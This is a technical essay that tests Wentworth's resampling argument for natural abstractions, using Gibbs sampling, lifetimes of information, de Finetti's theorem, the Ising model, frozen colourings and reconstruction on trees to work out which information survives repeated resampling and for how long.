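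Error-correcting codes get closer to what Wentworth wants. The [7,4] Hamming code stores four data bits together with three check bits, each of which is the parity of a different set of three data bits. Of the 128 possible strings of seven bits, only 16 are valid code words, and any two of these differ in at least three positions. If the 16 words are equally likely, all four bits of information survive resampling one position at a time or any two at once, because the remaining positions determine the word. Despite this protection, any three positions are statistically independent of one another, so knowing the bit at one position doesn't help predict the bit at any other.

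Repeated resampling therefore tests whether information survives the loss of a part, but not whether we can read it from one part. The gear's rotation and the structure of pencils looked like good abstractions because we could read them from one part.

### Resampling larger blocks

Lang and colleagues suggested resampling several parts at once. Mak and Hobert (2026) formally define each step of this resampling in *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers*. The step holds all the parts outside a chosen block fixed and redraws the whole block from its joint distribution given those parts. Mak and Hobert describe the step as a projection because it replaces any function of the state with its average over the block, which depends only on the parts outside.

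The connected-class theorem extends to runs that repeatedly resample every possible block of k parts. If we connect any two possible states that differ in at most k parts, the same proof shows that the surviving information is the entropy of the resulting connected classes. Similarly, a quantity survives exactly when we can work it out whichever k parts we remove.

Larger blocks add lines without removing any, so classes can merge but not split, and the surviving information never increases. The test is weak redundancy when k = 1 and strong redundancy when k = n − 1, where n is the number of parts and only one part remains outside the block. Block sizes in between give intermediate tests. For example, if m parts contain perfect copies of one coin toss and no other part carries information about it, the result survives as long as k is smaller than m.

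Resampling several variables at once deals with the awkward examples. Resampling the three parity bits in pairs connects all four states, because the other two bits can still flip together when one is held fixed, so none of the 2 bits of information survives. Resampling the children in pairs lets marbles move between any two of them and preserves only the total, which carries no information because we already knew it was 20. In the Hamming code, all 4 bits of information survive resampling in blocks of two, but none survive blocks of three, because some code words differ in exactly three positions and moves between such words connect all 16.

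In a variation on the marbles example, resampling larger blocks has the effect Lang and colleagues hoped for. Suppose nobody knows the total in advance, but two notebooks each record it correctly. Resampling one part at a time preserves everything, including each child's share. If we resample in pairs, marbles can move between children, but the total is preserved because we can always recover it from either an unchanged notebook or the children's unchanged holdings. Blocks of three can include a child and both notebooks, and then the total is lost too.

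Another way to move from weak to strong redundancy is to change what counts as a part. *calculating natural latents via resampling* suggests grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two sets of 500, each of which gives a reasonably precise estimate of the bias. But the choice of groups can affect what we find. If we treat the first two parity bits as one part and the third bit as the other, only the value of the third bit survives. Grouping the bits differently preserves a different one. Almost any way of halving the die rolls gives nearly the same answer, which is a reason to take the die's bias more seriously as an abstraction than any of the parity bits.

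Neither larger blocks nor grouping can help with the examples that motivated the approach. Any sequence of die rolls is possible if no face has probability zero, and any combination of genomes is possible when the frequency of a mutation is unknown. In a finite model of the gear, thermal jitter can in principle give any patch any average velocity. Each of these systems therefore has a single class, and since larger blocks can't split classes, no block size makes any information survive for ever. A thousand rolls of a die preserve their information far better than one coin with an unreliable record, but both lose it eventually, so endless resampling could distinguish them only by how long the loss takes.

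## How fast everything else is lost

We can use one formula to calculate, from the base distribution alone, how fast resampling erases any quantity in any system.

### The rate of forgetting

Start a system of n parts from its base distribution. Let f be any numerical function of the state, scaled to have variance 1. An update picks a part i at random and redraws it. Given the other parts, the old and new values of part i are independent draws from the same distribution. The average of old f times new f, given the other parts, is therefore the square of f's mean given those parts. If we average this over the other parts and subtract the square of f's overall mean, we get Var(E[f | all parts but i]), the variance in f that the other parts explain. The rest of the variance is what they can't explain, and the two add up to 1. Averaging over the choice of i gives

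Corr(f(X^0), f(X^1)) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ E[Var(f | all parts but i)].

The rate of forgetting is thus the average variance that the other parts cannot recover. It is zero exactly when f is weakly redundant, and otherwise it measures how far f is from being so. Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella (2024) use this identity in *Entropy contraction of the Gibbs sampler under log-concavity* to bound how fast the sampler converges.

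Suppose a record of a fair coin flip is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and let f be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The variance of f is 0.36 given the record and 0 given the coin. The average of these is 0.18, so the correlation between the values of f before and after one random update is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

After t updates the correlation is at least 0.82^t. For any f, it is at least the t-th power of the correlation after one update. We can split f into uncorrelated components that each shrink by a constant factor per update. *Structure and eigenvalues of heat-bath Markov chains* (2013) proves that none of these factors is negative, so they all lie between 0 and 1. The correlation after t updates is the average of their t-th powers, weighted by each component's share of the variance. This average is never below the t-th power of the average factor, which is the correlation after one update.

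The bound can be far below the actual correlation. Nine-tenths of the variance of the coin's score comes from the sum of the two scores, which shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per update, and the rest comes from their difference, which shrinks by a factor of 0.1. The difference disappears almost at once, after which the correlation falls at the slower rate of the sum. After ten updates the correlation is 0.31, whereas the bound is 0.14.

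### The noisy record, in bits

Suppose we update the coin and its record alternately, starting with the coin. Each new value has a correlation of 0.8 with the value it came from, so after t updates the newest value has a correlation of 0.8^t with the starting record. It carries 0.53 bits about that record after one update, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten, just as on the phone line with the same error rate. The other value is always one update older, so the pair carries as much information as the newest value did one update earlier, and still has 0.53 bits after two updates.

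Wentworth estimates that the pair has about a 20 per cent chance of losing its original value each time both parts are resampled, and that almost nothing is left after a hundred rounds. The second estimate is right by a wide margin, since the correlation after 200 updates is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

The 0.8 is an example of a *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of another. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) also calls it the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Contraction and Correlation Coefficients* (2025) notes that it equals 1 if and only if the two sides can extract a perfectly shared bit. For two parts with finitely many values, this is also the condition for some information to survive for ever. A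 maximal correlation below 1 limits how long any information can last.

The ordinary data-processing inequality guarantees only that relaying a message never adds information. A *strong* data-processing inequality gives a minimum fraction of the information that each step must lose. Raginsky (2014), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels*, cites Ahlswede and Gács's result that when a fair bit flips with probability ε, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information gets through. This fraction is the square of the maximal correlation, and it equals 64 per cent when the error rate is 10 per cent.

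The squared maximal correlation doesn't always limit the surviving bits in this way. Anantharam and colleagues found a counterexample to Erkip and Cover's claim that it does. *Entropy Contractions in Markov Chains* (Caputo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard inequalities between rates of loss for variance and for entropy are generally the best possible, so the gaps they allow do occur. We therefore can't convert a correlation into bits without knowing more about the system.

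### Independent parts forget within about a sweep

When the parts are independent, the Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum for the loss:

Var(f) ≤ Σᵢ E[Var(f | all parts but i)].

To see why, we can split f into a constant, terms that depend on one part each, terms that depend on two parts each, and so on, with every term averaging to zero over any part it involves. Because the parts are independent, these terms are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of f. If part i is missing, the other parts determine the terms that don't involve it but don't help predict the terms that do. A term involving k parts therefore counts k times on the right-hand side and once on the left.

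Each such term shrinks by a factor of 1 − k/n per update. The terms with k = 1 shrink most slowly, so after t updates every correlation is at most (1 − 1/n)^t. This bound is about 0.37 after one sweep (n updates) and 0.007 after five.

Even the average of all the parts fades exactly as fast as a single part does, because it consists entirely of one-part terms. With a thousand independent fair coins, each update changes the number of heads by at most one, but the standard deviation of that number is only about 16. A thousand random updates, about half of which change the count, are enough to move it that far. Similarly, if we already knew how common a mutation was in the population, resampling would erase its original count among a thousand genomes within about one sweep.

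Many bits about the start can remain in total even when every single quantity quickly loses its information about it. For example, after one sweep of random updates on a million independent fair coins, anyone who knows which coins the updates missed still has about 368,000 bits of information about the starting state.

Conversely, Ascolani and colleagues prove that if the parts are at all dependent, some quantity fades by less than 1/n per update. So if a quantity outlasts a sweep, that is evidence of dependence, but dependence is much more common than abstraction.

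### Coins with an unknown bias

Now suppose n = 1,000 coins from the same mint share an unknown bias. Uncertainty about a bias is usually described with a Beta(a, b) distribution, as though we had already seen a heads and b tails. Beta(1, 1) makes every bias equally likely. The n coins are the parts of the system, and the bias is not a part.

If S of the coins show heads and we redraw one of them, the new coin lands heads with probability

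(a + heads among the other coins) / (a + b + n − 1).

Averaging over which coin the update picks, the expected change in S is

−(S − na/(a + b)) × (a + b) / (n(n − 1 + a + b)).

The count therefore returns to its mean exponentially, with a time constant of n(n − 1 + a + b)/(a + b) updates, or (n − 1 + a + b)/(a + b) sweeps. For a thousand coins and a uniform prior, this is about 500 sweeps. If the count starts at 800 heads, 300 above the mean, we should expect it to be about 110 above the mean after 500 sweeps.

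Information about which coins show heads is lost much sooner. The difference between the scores of two coins decays with a time constant of slightly less than one sweep. Resampling thus separates the number of heads from their arrangement, and only the number is evidence about the bias.

The result also depends heavily on what we knew beforehand. If we knew the bias to within about five percentage points, with a = b = 50, the count would last only 11 sweeps. If we knew it exactly, the coins would be independent and the count would last one sweep.

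*Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2008) solves a version in which the bias is also a part, and each sweep redraws the bias and then all the coins. Each sweep multiplies the correlation of the count by n/(n + a + b), which again gives a timescale of about 500 sweeps for a thousand coins and a uniform prior. For a hundred coins that all start as heads, the paper also shows that the total variation distance from the base distribution is above 0.18 after 50 sweeps and below 0.02 after 200. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

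The lifetime of the count grows linearly with the number of coins, much more slowly than the exponential growth Wentworth expects of many large models.

### Measuring a stick

Wentworth's example of gradual loss is a stick of length L measured N times with independent errors. He redraws L given the measurements, then all the measurements given L, and repeats. He assumes a flat prior, under which L keeps drifting further from its starting value. To measure the loss in bits, we need a proper prior, so we give L a prior variance of 1 and each measurement an error variance of 1.

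The average of the measurements then has an error of variance 1/N. If lengths are measured from the prior mean, the best estimate of L is N/(N + 1) times that average. The correlation between the length before and after a sweep is therefore N/(N + 1), which agrees with the general formula that Diaconis and colleagues give for normal variables. After T sweeps the correlation is ρ = (N/(N + 1))^T. Two normal variables with correlation ρ have −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of mutual information, which gives the following amounts of information about the starting length.

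| Sweeps | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 bits | 6.1 bits |
| 10 | 1.2 bits | 4.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.11 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻⁸ bits | 1.2 bits |

The information lasts about a hundred times as long when there are a hundred times as many measurements. The amount of information left depends almost entirely on the ratio of sweeps to measurements, which is why the order of the limits mattered so much in the infinite version of the argument.

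### The objection that everything drifts to the mean

A reader of Wentworth's 2022 post argued that when jointly normal variables with imperfect correlations are redrawn repeatedly in a finite system, the information about their initial state falls to zero, even though each redraw adds fresh noise that maintains their variance. This corrected the reader's earlier objection that the variables would regress towards their mean until they had no variance left to carry information.

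The corrected objection is right. Our best forecast drifts to the mean. If a stick with a hundred measurements starts at a length of 2, two standard deviations above the prior mean, the forecast after 100 sweeps is 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Without knowing the starting length, we would forecast 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The actual length varies as much as it ever did, but it depends less and less on where it began.

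This happens in every finite system of normal variables that aren't related by an exact equation. Ascolani and colleagues give the rate at which the most persistent quantity in such a system fades, which we can calculate from the inverse of the covariance matrix. They also show that, for normal variables, the worst-case rate for relative entropy, the measure of distance that underlies mutual information, is within a factor of two of this rate. At least in this setting, how slowly correlations fade is a good guide to how long the bits last.

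The reader had also suggested continually rescaling the variables to keep their variance up. This doesn't work on the samples, because rescaling can't restore lost information, but it does work on the forecasts. Take any quantity, replace it with its expected value after one update, rescale the result to variance 1, and repeat. The components that fade faster disappear, and the slowest one remains. If we start with the face of a single coin from the mint, the procedure ends with the number of heads among all the coins. It can therefore find the long-lived quantity, even though resampling forever would erase it.

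The resampling argument therefore has to be a claim about how long information lasts in such systems, rather than about what survives forever. Wentworth accepts this when he discusses the stick, writing that in practice the aim is to find information that takes a long time to disappear.

### Lifetimes in sweeps

A suitable definition follows from the rate identity. The *lifetime* of a quantity f, in sweeps, is

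Var(f) / Σᵢ E[Var(f | all parts but i)].

After s sweeps of random updates, a quantity with lifetime τ still has a correlation of at least about e^(−s/τ) with its starting value. If the parts are independent, no lifetime exceeds 1. The sum of the scores of the coin and its noisy record has a lifetime of 5, and the number of heads among the thousand coins has a lifetime of about 500.

Other definitions of lifetime can give very different answers. *Dynamic Variational Study of Chaos* (2017), which concerns disordered magnets, distinguishes a quantity's integrated time, based on the area under its correlation curve, from the exponential time, which is set by the slowest rate in the whole chain. For the face of one particular coin from the mint, the lifetime by the definition above is 1.5 sweeps, the integrated time is about 168, and the exponential time is about 500. They differ because about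 a third of the face's variance reflects the overall number of heads and so fades slowly, while the rest is gone within a sweep or two. The 1.5-sweep lifetime suits the present purpose best, because the correlation that lasts for hundreds of sweeps is due to the overall number of heads.

We can also use lifetimes to search for abstractions. *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems* (2012) proves that any guess at the slowest quantity gives a timescale no longer than the true one, so we can improve the guess by adjusting it to lengthen the timescale. Chemists now use this principle to find the slow motions of molecules. *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (2013) extends the search to the next-slowest quantities by requiring each to be uncorrelated with those already found. The same method works for resampling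 because a random-order Gibbs sampler is reversible.

The longest lifetime in a system is also a standard object in the study of sampling. *Optimal Mixing via Tensorization for Random Independent Sets on Arbitrary Trees* (2023) defines *approximate tensorization of variance* with constant C as the condition that

Var(f) ≤ C Σᵢ E[Var(f | all parts but i)]

for every f. This is the Efron–Stein inequality with some slack for dependence. The smallest C that works is the longest lifetime.

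For parts with two values each, a result in *Spectral Independence and Local-to-Global Techniques for Optimal Mixing of Markov Chains* (2023) implies that C is at least the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between the parts. If every pair of parts has the same positive correlation r, that eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. For a thousand coins with a uniform prior, r is 1/3, so this lower limit is 334 sweeps, compared with an actual lifetime of about 500. Even very weak correlations can make a quantity last long if many parts share them. For example, a million parts with pairwise correlations of 0.001 have some quantity that lasts at least a thousand sweeps.

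The gear is an extreme case. Suppose that a cubic centimetre of iron has a speed we are unsure of by about one metre per second, and that each atom adds an independent jitter of 200 metres per second. For n such noisy readings, the lifetime of their average is

1 + (n − 1) × (prior variance / jitter variance),

which for 8.5 × 10²² atoms is about 2 × 10¹⁸ sweeps. If we divide the metal into cubic micrometres instead, there are far fewer parts, but each is a far better reading, and the lifetime comes out the same. Real atoms don't jitter independently, so the figure is only a rough one. Nor does it tell us how long the gear will spin. Friction might stop it within a minute, but a sweep is a round of forgetting and guessing, not a length of time.

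### What a threshold needs

Wentworth requires only that the timescale be large. To turn this into a test, we have to fix the parts and the updating scheme before choosing a number of sweeps, although the scheme usually matters less than one might expect. If we treat the bias as one part and the thousand coins together as another, the formulas of Diaconis and colleagues give a time constant of about 500 sweeps for updates in a fixed order and about 1,000 for random updates. *Solidarity of Gibbs Samplers* (2023) shows that if every quantity fades at some minimum rate under random updates, the same is true under fixed-order updates, and vice versa.

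A quantity can also have a long lifetime when there are very few copies. If a coin's record is wrong only one time in a million, the sum of the coin's score and the record's score has a lifetime of 500,000 sweeps, the same as the number of heads among a million coins with a uniform prior on their shared bias. The coin and its record are two very accurate copies of one bit. Only the million coins, which hold a million poor readings of one bias, resemble the gear.

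Resampling larger blocks distinguishes these cases. Redrawing the coin and its record together destroys the information immediately. If we redraw k of the n minted coins at a time, and count a sweep as n redrawn coins, the lifetime of the count is (n − k + a + b)/(a + b) sweeps. For a thousand coins and a uniform prior, redrawing half of the coins at a time instead of one reduces the lifetime only from about 500 sweeps to 251. A threshold should therefore require a long lifetime even when each update redraws a substantial fraction of the parts.

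A test based on lifetimes should also require a minimum amount of information. Suppose a lamp lights only when twenty fair coins all land heads. Resampling one part at a time never changes whether the lamp is lit, so this variable has an infinite lifetime. But it carries only 0.00002 bits on average, because the lamp is almost never lit. The lifetime doesn't reflect how little information this is, because its definition divides by the variance.

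Stating the threshold in bits also solves the problem that a single abstraction can have many lifetimes. In the version of the coin example that Diaconis and colleagues solve, with a thousand coins and a uniform prior, the count lasts about 500 sweeps. The slowest quantity that depends on the square of the count, and is uncorrelated with the count itself, lasts 167. The corresponding quantity for the cube lasts 84. Resampling gradually blurs our knowledge of the count, starting with the finest details, so there is no natural cutoff. We can instead ask how precisely we still know the count, or the length of the stick, after a given number of sweeps. For example, if we require at least one bit after 100 sweeps, the length of the stick qualifies once there are about 700 measurements.

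## What the argument assumes about mixing

The 2022 argument assumes that resampling erases some information about the starting state and keeps the rest. A finite system with no forbidden states eventually loses all of this information, so the argument requires systems too large to mix as a whole. It also requires the detail to mix, because if a run erased nothing, the summary F would be the complete starting state. A long mixing time meets only the first requirement, because it shows that some information lasts but not how much.

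### Which limit comes first

Suppose n coins from the mint share an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Each coin has its own random clock, which rings once per sweep on average, and the coin is redrawn whenever its clock rings. After s sweeps, the number of heads has a correlation of e^(−2s/(n+1)) with its starting value.

Wentworth's three ways of taking the limit give three different values for the correlation. For any fixed number of coins n, the correlation goes to 0 as the number of sweeps s grows. If we instead fix s and let n grow, it goes to 1. After 100 sweeps, for example, it is 0.82 for a thousand coins and 0.9998 for a million. If both grow together, with one sweep for every two coins, it approaches 0.37.

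Real systems are finite, so each of these limits is an approximation. Taking the size to infinity first is a good approximation when the run is short compared with the lifetime of the quantity in question. It works for a million sweeps on a gear whose speed lasts 10¹⁸ sweeps, but not for a million sweeps on a thousand coins. Wentworth's argument depends on taking the limits in this order, and this report does so from here on.

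### A theorem for infinite systems

With infinitely many parts, infinitely many clocks ring in any interval, however short, so there is no first update. The process still makes sense if each part has only a few neighbours. To find a part's value at some moment, we look up when its clock last rang and what values its neighbours had then. We find those values the same way, and so on back to the start. If every part has four neighbours, tracing back t sweeps leads to at most e^(3t) parts on average, or about 400 for a run of two sweeps.

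The *tail information* T replaces the class used in the finite theorem. T is everything we can still determine whichever finite set of parts we ignore. For an infinite row of coins, T includes the long-run fraction of heads but not the result of the first toss. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures*, call functions of T macroscopic observables because local changes don't affect them.

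Suppose that every part has finitely many possible values and a limited number of neighbours, and that each value has positive probability whatever the other parts are doing. Suppose also that the starting state comes from the base distribution. Then:

1. A quantity keeps its value for ever exactly when it is a function of T.
2. The distribution of X^t given X^0 settles to p(x | T), the base distribution given the starting value of T.
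3. For any finite set of parts A, I(A; everything beyond distance r | T) → 0 as r → ∞.

In *Lectures on Infinite Interacting Systems*, Stroock (1978) draws on work with Richard Holley to prove the first two statements for parts on a grid that can each take two values. The reasoning below works for any finite number of values.

Suppose no update changes a quantity f. When the clock of part i rings, that part can take any of its values, so f must be the same for every value of part i. In other words, f doesn't depend on part i. Positive probabilities also guarantee that changing one part never leads from typical states into a set of states with total probability zero. We can therefore repeat the step with a second part, then a third, and so on, which shows that f doesn't depend on any finite set of parts and is therefore a function of T.

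In the other direction, Lang and colleagues' sketch covered only finitely many updates, and the formula for the rate of forgetting extends it to infinitely many. The rate is the sum, over all parts, of the average variance in f that remains when the other parts are known. For a function of T, every term is zero, so the infinite sum is zero and the correlation stays at exactly 1. Stroock proves the version of the formula used here.

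The same formula gives the second statement. As in a finite system, we can split any quantity into components that fade at constant rates. The components with a rate of zero are the functions of T, and all the others eventually vanish. In the long run, knowing the complete starting state therefore gives no better predictions than knowing only T. So F is T, and the surviving information is H(T), just as it was H(C) for the connected classes.

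For the third statement, write "far" for everything beyond distance r. Anyone who knows the far parts already knows T, so

I(A; far | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | far).

Friedli and Velenik use the backward martingale convergence theorem, which implies that the probabilities for A given the far parts converge to those given T as r grows. The difference between the two entropies then goes to zero.

This repairs most of the 2022 argument. Premise 3, that the run settles to a limit that can depend on its starting point, is now a theorem, although T may contain no information. Premise 7 holds in full, because whatever neighbouring blankets agree on in the limit is a function of T. Premise 6, the locality theorem with the faulty proof, holds for undirected graphs, because someone who knows every part outside a finite region learns nothing more from T. Given T, the region therefore still depends on the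 rest only through its neighbours.

The conclusion should be restricted to sequences that start from a finite blanket. The third statement covers all of these, because blankets that don't overlap must eventually lie entirely outside any finite region. Wentworth also allows infinite blankets, for which the claim can fail. One counterexample has infinitely many separate phone lines, each with a 10 per cent error rate, and the n-th blanket consists of the n-th listener on every line. A single line still carries a little information after any number of calls, so infinitely many lines together carry infinitely many bits. T contains no information here, so conditioning on it doesn't change this.

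Positive probabilities also remove a problem in the finite theorem, where parity bits survived resampling one variable at a time but disappeared when we resampled pairs. In the infinite theorem, anything that survives single-variable updates is a function of T, and functions of T survive resampling any finite block.

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the detail fades or what distance counts as "far". Holley and Stroock (1976) showed in *Applications of the Stochastic Ising Model to the Gibbs States* that if resampling erases local details exponentially fast, at a rate that holds for every finite region and every arrangement around it, then the influence of distant parts on a local patch also falls exponentially with distance. Without such a rate, the influence can fall much more slowly.

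The theorem also assumes that the starting state is typical of the base distribution, and a modeller could easily be wrong about that. *Attractor properties of non-reversible dynamics w.r.t invariant Gibbs measures on the lattice* (2014) reports partly reassuring results by Holley and by Higuchi and Shiga for two-valued parts on a grid with the same rules everywhere. If the starting distribution looks the same at every location, any distribution that the run approaches must have the same local conditional probabilities as the base distribution. In this setting, the wrong start can therefore affect how likely each value of T is, but resampling corrects the local detail.

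### Genomes and de Finetti's theorem

Wentworth's genomes don't fit the theorem as stated, because they have no local neighbourhoods. But they are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a probability distribution at random and then drawn every member from it independently.

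T is that unknown distribution. We can work it out from long-run frequencies, which don't change if we ignore a finite number of genomes. When we discard one genome, we can still determine T exactly from the infinitely many others, so we redraw the genome from T. The first time a genome's clock rings, it loses all information about its original letters except what T implies. After five sweeps, only 0.7 per cent of genomes have not been redrawn, and the frequency of every mutation is unchanged.

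This case satisfies the conclusion even though premise 4 fails. Any two groups of genomes are exactly independent given T, not just distant ones, which is more than the conclusion requires. This holds even when some probabilities are zero. If a mutation is absent, the redrawn genomes never have it, and its absence is part of T.

In a population of eight billion genomes, with a uniform prior on a mutation's frequency, the correlation between the frequency and its starting value decays with a time constant of four billion sweeps.

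The simple model of the gear, in which every atom has the same unknown speed plus its own independent jitter, is also exchangeable, and its T is the speed. No finite shell of metal is a Markov blanket in this model, because the atoms in the shell give only an estimate of the speed, and the atoms outside would improve it. The speed survives resampling because infinitely many parts depend on one unknown number. Something can also survive when each part depends only on its neighbours and every value always has nonzero probability, though it is less obvious how. The best-understood example is a magnet.

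### The Ising model

In the two-dimensional Ising model, each site of a square grid points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours tend to agree. The probability of a state x is

p(x) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ xᵢxⱼ),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means a colder magnet. To resample a site, we add up its four neighbours to get a total s and set the site to up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2βs)). At β = 0.44 the site comes up with probability 0.97 if all four neighbours are up, 0.85 if three are, and 0.5 if they are evenly split.

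The model's behaviour changes at the critical value β_c = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.441. *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* (Lubetzky and Sly, 2010) notes that, on an infinite grid, the local rules determine the overall distribution up to and including β_c, but are compatible with more than one above it. Up to and including β_c, T therefore contains no information and nothing survives resampling.

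For these colder magnets, Friedli and Velenik describe two pure cases, one with most sites up and one with most sites down. Every other distribution with the same local rules is a mixture of the two. In an equal mixture, T contains exactly one bit of information, the sign of the *magnetisation* (the average over all the sites).

At β = 0.5, about 12 per cent below the critical temperature, the exact formula for the magnetisation gives 0.91. A single site therefore matches the overall sign with probability 0.956 and carries 0.74 bits about it. Two sites at opposite ends of a huge grid agree about 92 per cent of the time, but once the overall sign is known, they are almost independent. This is close to Wentworth's description of the gear. All the premises also hold, if 3, 6 and 7 are taken in their repaired versions.

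Whether the bit survives depends on how uncertain we are about the magnet as a whole, as well as on the local rules. If we know in advance that most sites point up, we learn nothing new from the sign and no information survives, although every site still behaves the same way given its neighbours. The graph and its factors alone therefore don't determine what counts as an abstraction here.

In a finite box of side L, which has L² sites, the three temperature ranges differ in how long the information takes to disappear.

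**Above the critical temperature.** Lubetzky and Sly report that in 1994 Martinelli and Olivieri proved a bound on the rate of loss that doesn't depend on the size of the box. The bound is on relative entropy, so it limits the surviving bits as well as the correlations. A starting state contains at most L² bits and every sweep removes at least a fixed fraction of those remaining, so less than one bit is left after a number of sweeps proportional to the logarithm of L². With n sites, that is on the order of n log n updates. Premise 3 here allows no dependence on the starting state. The conclusion is still true but trivial, since distant sites are nearly independent whether or not we condition on anything.

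Below the critical temperature, the result depends on the edge of the box. With a free boundary, where the sites at the edge have no neighbours outside, the time to forget the sign grows exponentially with L. Lubetzky and Sly credit Schonmann with first proving this in 1987 for sufficiently cold magnets, and Chayes, Chayes and Schonmann with extending it to every β above β_c. To reverse its sign, the box has to pass through exponentially unlikely states in which a wall between an up region and a down region stretches from one side to the other. At β = 0.5, the exact formula shows that the probability of a straight wall falls exponentially with its length, at a rate of about 0.23 per site. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the sign lasts on the order of 10¹⁰ sweeps for L = 100 and 10²⁰ for L = 200.

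If we instead fix all the sites just outside the edge to be up, the box almost always has positive magnetisation. Mixing then doesn't require a domain wall to cross the box, and the sign of the magnetisation no longer carries a bit that resampling could preserve.

Lubetzky and Sly proved that at the critical temperature the mixing time is at most some power of L, whether the boundary is fixed, free or periodic (with opposite edges joined). They also showed that the slowest rate of loss corresponds to at least a constant times L^(7/4) sweeps. Simulations suggest that the exponent is about 2.17, which would mean roughly 20,000 sweeps for L = 100 and three million for L = 1,000.

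The time the cold magnet keeps its bit grows exponentially with the side length of the box, and so with the square root of the number of sites, rather than with the number itself as in Wentworth's rule of thumb. In three dimensions, according to Lubetzky and Sly, the growth is expected to be exponential in the area of a face instead. The magnet still keeps its bit far longer than the coins keep their count, which lasts only for a time proportional to the number of coins. The count can drift gradually through values that are about equally likely, but the magnet has to pass through very improbable states to lose its bit.

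The critical magnet also shows that a lifetime can grow with the size of the system even though nothing survives in the infinite limit. Its lifetime grows as about n^1.09, where n = L² is the number of sites, which is slightly faster than the lifetime of the coins. But the average magnetisation of a critical box shrinks towards zero as the box grows, so the infinite grid has no such quantity to preserve. Instead, information fades extremely slowly. If the exponent of 2.17 is right, the usual scaling theory implies that each halving of a site's correlation with its starting value takes about 400 times as long as the one before. The correlation between sites also falls slowly, with the fourth root of the distance, so it halves only when the distance grows 16-fold. Holley and Stroock give the critical magnet as their example of a magnet whose overall distribution is unique but whose distant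 parts don't become independent exponentially fast.

### Slow mixing without a small summary

The cold magnet has a single bit that lasts and detail that doesn't. Many other systems that mix slowly keep much more.

#### Frozen colourings

In the kagome lattice, triangles share corners so that every corner belongs to exactly two triangles. If each corner holds a part coloured red, green or blue, and neighbours must differ, then every triangle contains all three colours. When we resample one part, its neighbours include both of the other colours, so it can only take its old colour again, and no such update ever changes the colouring.

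The physicist Rodney Baxter calculated the number of such colourings in 1970. On a large lattice, each additional part multiplies the number by about 1.13, which adds 0.18 bits. A million parts therefore keep about 180,000 bits forever. Resampling up to five parts at once still changes nothing, because any two colourings differ in at least six parts. The differences have to run round a closed loop, and the smallest loop is a hexagon.

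This case satisfies all the original premises. The interactions are local, and the run settles to a limit because the colouring never changes. Far-apart parts are independent given F, but only because F is the complete colouring. The repaired theorem excludes this case by requiring every colour to be possible at every update, a requirement the 2022 argument lacked.

We could satisfy the requirement by making clashes very unlikely instead of impossible, say by multiplying a state's probability by one millionth for each pair of neighbours with the same colour. A part in a clash-free colouring then changes about twice in 10¹² updates, because both colours it could change to would clash with two neighbours. The colouring is no longer permanent, but a test that required only a long lifetime would still count most of it as an abstraction. Unlike in the coins and the cold magnet, adding more parts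 doesn't make the individual colours last longer.

#### Glasses and hard disks

Even if information lasts longer in larger systems, the summary isn't guaranteed to be small either. A million separate Ising boxes of side 100 at β = 0.5 would each keep their own sign for around 10¹⁰ sweeps, so the whole system would keep a million bits. We can read each bit from almost any site in its box, and larger boxes would keep the bits longer. A hard disk similarly stores each bit in the shared orientation of many atoms. Its contents are tiny compared with a description of all its atoms, but F has to include every file.

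In a *spin glass*, each interacting pair of sites is randomly set to favor either matching or opposite values, and no arrangement satisfies every pair. In some versions where every site interacts with every other, the likely states form separate valleys, and both the number of valleys and the time needed to leave one grow exponentially with the number of sites. The valley in which a run starts is therefore long-lived information. But unlike the bits on a disk, whose locations we know, the valley may have no simpler description than a typical state, and identifying it takes a number of bits proportional to the size of the system. These versions break premise 4 because they aren't local, but locality wouldn't have prevented the problem, as trees show.

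#### Trees above the reconstruction threshold

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and phones the result to two people, each of whom phones two more, and so on without end. Each call independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing on the wrong result. This is the Ising model on a tree with a free boundary. Any single chain of calls eventually loses the message, but the number of listeners doubles at each step, and together they may know more about the toss than any one of them does.

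Score heads as +1 and tails as −1, and add up the scores of everyone in generation n. With d calls per person and a correlation of θ per call, the squared correlation between this sum and the original coin is

λⁿ / (1 + ((d − 1)/d)(λ + λ² + … + λⁿ)), where λ = dθ².

Over many generations, this correlation goes to zero if λ is below 1 and settles at a positive number if λ is above 1. With two calls each and a 10 per cent error rate, λ is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, and the correlation settles at 0.66. With two calls each, λ falls below 1 when the error rate exceeds about 14.6 per cent. Researchers call the recovery of the coin from distant generations *reconstruction*. It resembles Wentworth's strings, where only the average over a whole generation preserved the original length.

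Coquille, Külske and Le Ny give the history of this threshold in *Non-Atomicity of the extremal decomposition of the free state for finite-spin models*. If dθ is at most 1, the local rules allow only one overall distribution. If dθ is above 1 but dθ² is below 1, they allow several, but T still contains no information in the free-boundary case. For example, with 20 per cent errors and two calls each, dθ is 1.2 and dθ² is 0.72, so the listeners in a distant generation can't recover the coin even by pooling all their reports. If dθ² is above 1, T contains information.

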